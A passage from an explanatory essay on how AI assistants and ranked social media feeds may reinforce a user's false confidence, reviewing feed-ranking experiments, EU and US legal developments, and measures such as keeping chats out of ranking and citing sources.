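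An assistant can also be right about the facts and still be paternalistic. Ruth may know that most supplement businesses fail but still want to try, and it is her money. Anderson and colleagues accept that heavy-handed guidance can put people off. They reply that an assistant should explain why it disagrees, relate its objection to the user's goals and let the user overrule it.

This reply is convincing as long as overruling the assistant changes what it does but not its estimates. If Ruth decides to go ahead, the assistant should help her find a supplier and write the label. But if she asks again next month how likely she is to succeed, and only her determination has changed, it should give her the same estimate.

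## Changes to the feed and to the data that joins the two

Platforms can change which posts their ranking favors, users can choose different feeds, and companies can keep data from an assistant out of the feed. Switching people to a newest-first feed had little detectable effect on their opinions in the experiments described earlier. Researchers have had more success moving particular kinds of posts up or down, but they measured how people felt about the other political party, not whether people were overconfident in an idea.

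### Moving hostile posts up or down

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the X feeds of Democrats and Republicans who had installed a browser extension. They describe the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the study in 2025. When a participant opened the For You feed, a language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about 11% of the average participant's feed.

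After three days with their usual feed, 1,256 people took part in one of two week-long experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the person's own politics, so people saw 23% more.

| Change compared with the control group, on scales from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
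|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the +2.1 effect runs from 0.2 to 4.1. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes a chance result less likely. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

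Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time on X, reposts or likes, and they conclude that any effect on engagement would be small. That conclusion seems a little too strong. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The study was too small to confirm or rule out a drop of that size, which a company might well care about.

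### Five other rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. It randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

Most of the alternatives drew on an idea called bridging, which means raising posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to approve of. Suppose Democrats would rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans would rate it 1, while both would rate another post 3. The averages are equal, but a bridging score can use the lower of the two ratings:

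bridging score = the smaller of (Democrats' rating, Republicans' rating)

The divisive post then scores 1 and the other scores 3. The five rankings worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts and comments whose language showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and also lowered posts and comments with insults, moral outrage or attacks on people's identity.
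- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that scored at least 3 by the formula above. A language model predicted the ratings.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news organizations with a range of political leanings, matched to subjects already in the person's feed. These made up at most 15% of what the person saw.

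Only Diverse Approval was designed to predict approval from both parties. The two Uprank rankings scored posts by their language, on the theory that constructive language appeals across divides.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
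| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The average effect on affective polarization was tiny, about half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to twice that. The measure combined how warmly people felt toward each party with how comfortable they were with having friends in each. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40, but this change was not statistically significant by itself.

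Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* suggests that the platforms' usual rankings tend to polarize and that most alternatives would be better, because all five rankings appeared to reduce polarization. This is weaker evidence than five separate successes would be, because the researchers compared every ranking with the same control group. If polarization in that group rose by chance, all five rankings would appear to reduce it.

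The published average effects of all five rankings on time spent on each platform are almost identical to those of the two Uprank rankings combined, so they probably describe only those two. For X, a simple average of the five separate estimates is an increase of 0.13 minutes a day, not the published 0.32.

The study's subtitle claim of less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement" holds for X with four of the five rankings, but people typically spent about 7% less time on Facebook. Stafford points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, and speculates that X's usual feed had become so infuriating that the alternatives came as a relief. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own account of the results, says the team doesn't know why the platforms differed.

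People's trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but their experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers measured these experiences by asking about meaningful connections, useful things learned, upsetting experiences and content that seemed bad for the world. They detected no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it.

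They also detected no effect on knowledge of the news, the outcome closest to distortion. Participants judged whether each of five recent headlines was true or false. Even Add News didn't improve their answers, and its estimated effect was slightly negative. Five headlines are a crude test, but the result suggests that a feed can make people a little less hostile without making them better informed.

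### What these rankings would do for Ruth

Neither study measured false confidence in a personal belief or a business plan, and a ranking that reduces hostility might do nothing for Ruth. It could even make her problem worse, because the Uprank rankings favored personal stories, among other things, and the stranger's post about the mineral is a sincere personal story. Diverse Approval might not help either, since Democrats and Republicans with migraines could both like a post about a cure.

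In Ruth's case, the relevant divide is between people who believe in the supplement and people who doubt it. A bridging system for health claims could rank posts higher when both groups find them useful, such as the pharmacist's remark that migraines often stop for a while on their own. Community Notes applies a similar principle to corrections, but no published experiment appears to have ranked ordinary posts about health or business this way.

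A version of Add News might help her more. If her feed inserted a report on a careful trial of the mineral, she would have evidence that doesn't depend on her story or on strangers' successes. In the model of weekly rounds, this would raise r, the rate of correction, and perhaps lower F, the feed's reinforcement. It would work only if somebody had run such a trial and she believed the report.

### Why small effects may still matter

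A platform can change its ranking for everyone and keep the change for years. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reports that short interventions, such as a single conversation or quiz, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect wears off. A new ranking has a smaller effect, 1.5 points in the project's results, but it may last as long as the ranking does. US affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the long run, so by the project's comparison the effect would equal two and a half years of that rise.

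Its team expects larger effects if a platform adopts these rankings for everyone. People who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, and journalists and politicians may write differently if calmer posts reach more people. Both effects are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. People could also learn to exploit a new ranking. If it favored personal stories, someone selling a useless supplement could start every advertisement with one.

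The browser extensions also changed only part of people's feeds. They worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones, where participants could still see hostile posts. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If a participant at that minimum had the average effect, and the effect grew in proportion to the share of use covered, changing the phone feed too would increase it from 0.027 to 0.09 standard deviations. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could still have missed an effect that small, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

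But an effect on phones might not be proportional, since people may read differently there. Piccardi and colleagues asked their participants to use X only through its website, which could partly explain why their effect seems larger. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because their 2.1 points measure warmth toward the other party alone, while the 1.5 points measure the gap between the parties.

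The people who installed the extensions were also unusual. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people to recruit their sample, and 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. Only 3,739 completed the final survey. People left the alternative rankings and the control group at similar rates, so the comparison between them is fair, but those who stayed may not resemble ordinary users. The final survey took place three to four months after the new rankings began, so it measured effects on attitudes over that period, not over six months.

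### Feeds that users choose

Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system for making feeds on the AT Protocol, the shared technical standard behind the social network Bluesky. They plan to let people use or create feeds with goals like those in the experiment, without waiting for a large platform to change its ranking. There appear to be no published results yet on how such feeds affect beliefs.

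A choice of feeds would help most with filter bubbles, because the user, not the platform, would decide what the ranking favors. It could do little about echo chambers that people want. Ruth could pick a feed made entirely of supplement success stories and might then feel she had done her research. Many people also don't use a choice when they have one. Most participants in the X experiment had been using the ranked feed before it began.

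The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) makes one such choice a legal right. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that isn't based on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to assess or predict traits such as a person's interests or behavior. A feed without profiling couldn't use Ruth's chats to infer what she wants to see, so the law also gives Europeans a way to keep their chats from being used like this. But platforms can keep a profiled feed as the default, and a feed without profiling may still contain posts from every supplement seller Ruth follows.

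US courts have so far concentrated on features that keep young people on a platform. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Both companies have appealed.

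A New Mexico jury also ruled against Meta in March and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August, the judge added $567 million and ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The order is unusual in covering both feeds and chatbots, but it applies only to children in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal. The time limit averages about three hours a day, which is more than enough for a week like Ruth's.

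Later that month, Meta ended another trial by settling with 52 attorneys general. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' daily and late-night use, without admitting wrongdoing. Some observers doubt that a law or court order could constitutionally have required the same changes, according to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). In October, Meta settled another addiction lawsuit shortly before trial (*Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*, CBS News, 2026).

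These cases give companies a financial reason to make their platforms less absorbing. However, the limits on use protect teenagers, so they wouldn't change an adult's feed. They also reduce how long people scroll rather than change which posts they see.

### Cutting the paths between assistant and feed

Other measures would act on the connections between the two systems.

| Measure | Path it would cut | Has anyone tried it? | Would it change what the user does? |
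|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chats out of ranking | Data, from assistant to feed | Yes, this was Meta's practice before December 16, 2025 | No |
| Let users opt out | The same path, for those who opt out | Meta has such a setting for data from other businesses, but not for chats | Only by asking for one decision |
| Label AI-assisted posts | Content, from assistant to readers | No published trial appears to have tested the effect on false confidence in a ranked feed | Perhaps, if the user gets fewer likes |
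| Name sources in public answers | Content, from posts to assistant and back to readers | In part, since Grok names a source in some answers | Perhaps, if the user checks the source |

Keeping chats out of ranking might do little for Ruth, because her posting and reading would reveal her interest to the ranking system anyway. Meta compares learning about an interest from a chat to learning about it from a post or a liked page. Excluding chats would matter more for someone who discusses an idea only with an assistant and has never searched for it or clicked on it in a feed.

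In the model of weekly rounds, Ruth's distortion grew even without the data link. To stop the growth, the platform would also have to cut the feed's reinforcement by a third. The model's numbers are invented, but they illustrate why removing a weak path may not be enough.

Meta could also take the smaller step of extending its promise about sensitive subjects from ads to posts. A chat about migraines would then not affect Ruth's feed.

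A real opt-out would let people keep using the assistant without having their chats used to rank their feeds. But the people who used it would probably be the ones who already worry about their feeds. An opt-in rule, which would keep chats out of ranking unless the user agreed, would protect people like Ruth even if they never noticed a problem. An opt-out would at least make research easier. Meta could remind a random group of users about the setting, then check whether their feeds and beliefs changed compared with everyone else's.

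Labels on AI-assisted posts are supposed to help readers notice when many posts come from the same source. Ruth's readers might give her post less weight if they knew an assistant had supplied some of its phrases. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, advice influenced people about as much when they thought an AI had written it, so a label could fail to change how much weight readers give a post.

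A platform would also struggle to decide what to label. An assistant might have corrected Ruth's spelling or given her the whole argument, and detection software can't reliably tell whether a person used AI. If only some people admitted using it, readers might wrongly treat every unlabeled post as independent. A notice that several posts share a claim from the same source might be more useful, but the platform would first have to find that source.

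If an assistant cited sources in its public answers, readers could see what it relied on. Most of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's study didn't name any. If a stranger asked Grok whether the mineral prevents migraines, a link to Ruth's post would at least show that the evidence was one person's story.

Links alone wouldn't ensure accuracy, because an assistant can still be selective about its sources. It would help if the assistant also stated what kind of evidence each source provides and counted repeated reports of one story as one piece of evidence. Readers could then tell a trial from an anecdote without opening the links.

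None of these measures would stop Ruth from bringing an idea from her assistant to her feed herself. A platform could reduce the effect by letting her reset her recommendations, but she would still be following the accounts that the ranking had introduced to her. A better reset would also list those accounts and let her choose which to keep. Either reset would help only if she wanted to change her feed, and she might not want to after a week of praise.

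### Measures worth taking even without compounding

Several of these changes would help even if assistants and feeds did not worsen each other's effects. Ranking hostile posts lower made people less angry while they used X, whether or not they also used an assistant. Named sources would help anyone reading a public thread, including people who have never used an assistant. Reports of good trials could correct a mistake that began in a feed, in a conversation with an assistant or in a conversation with family.

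For now, privacy is a stronger argument than accuracy for giving people a real opt-out that keeps their chats out of feed ranking. Ruth may not want her questions about her health to determine which posts she sees. Cutting the data link would make people's beliefs more accurate only if the link affects belief. It could do that without starting a loop, since a feed that used a chat could mislead someone just once, but nobody has shown that this happens.
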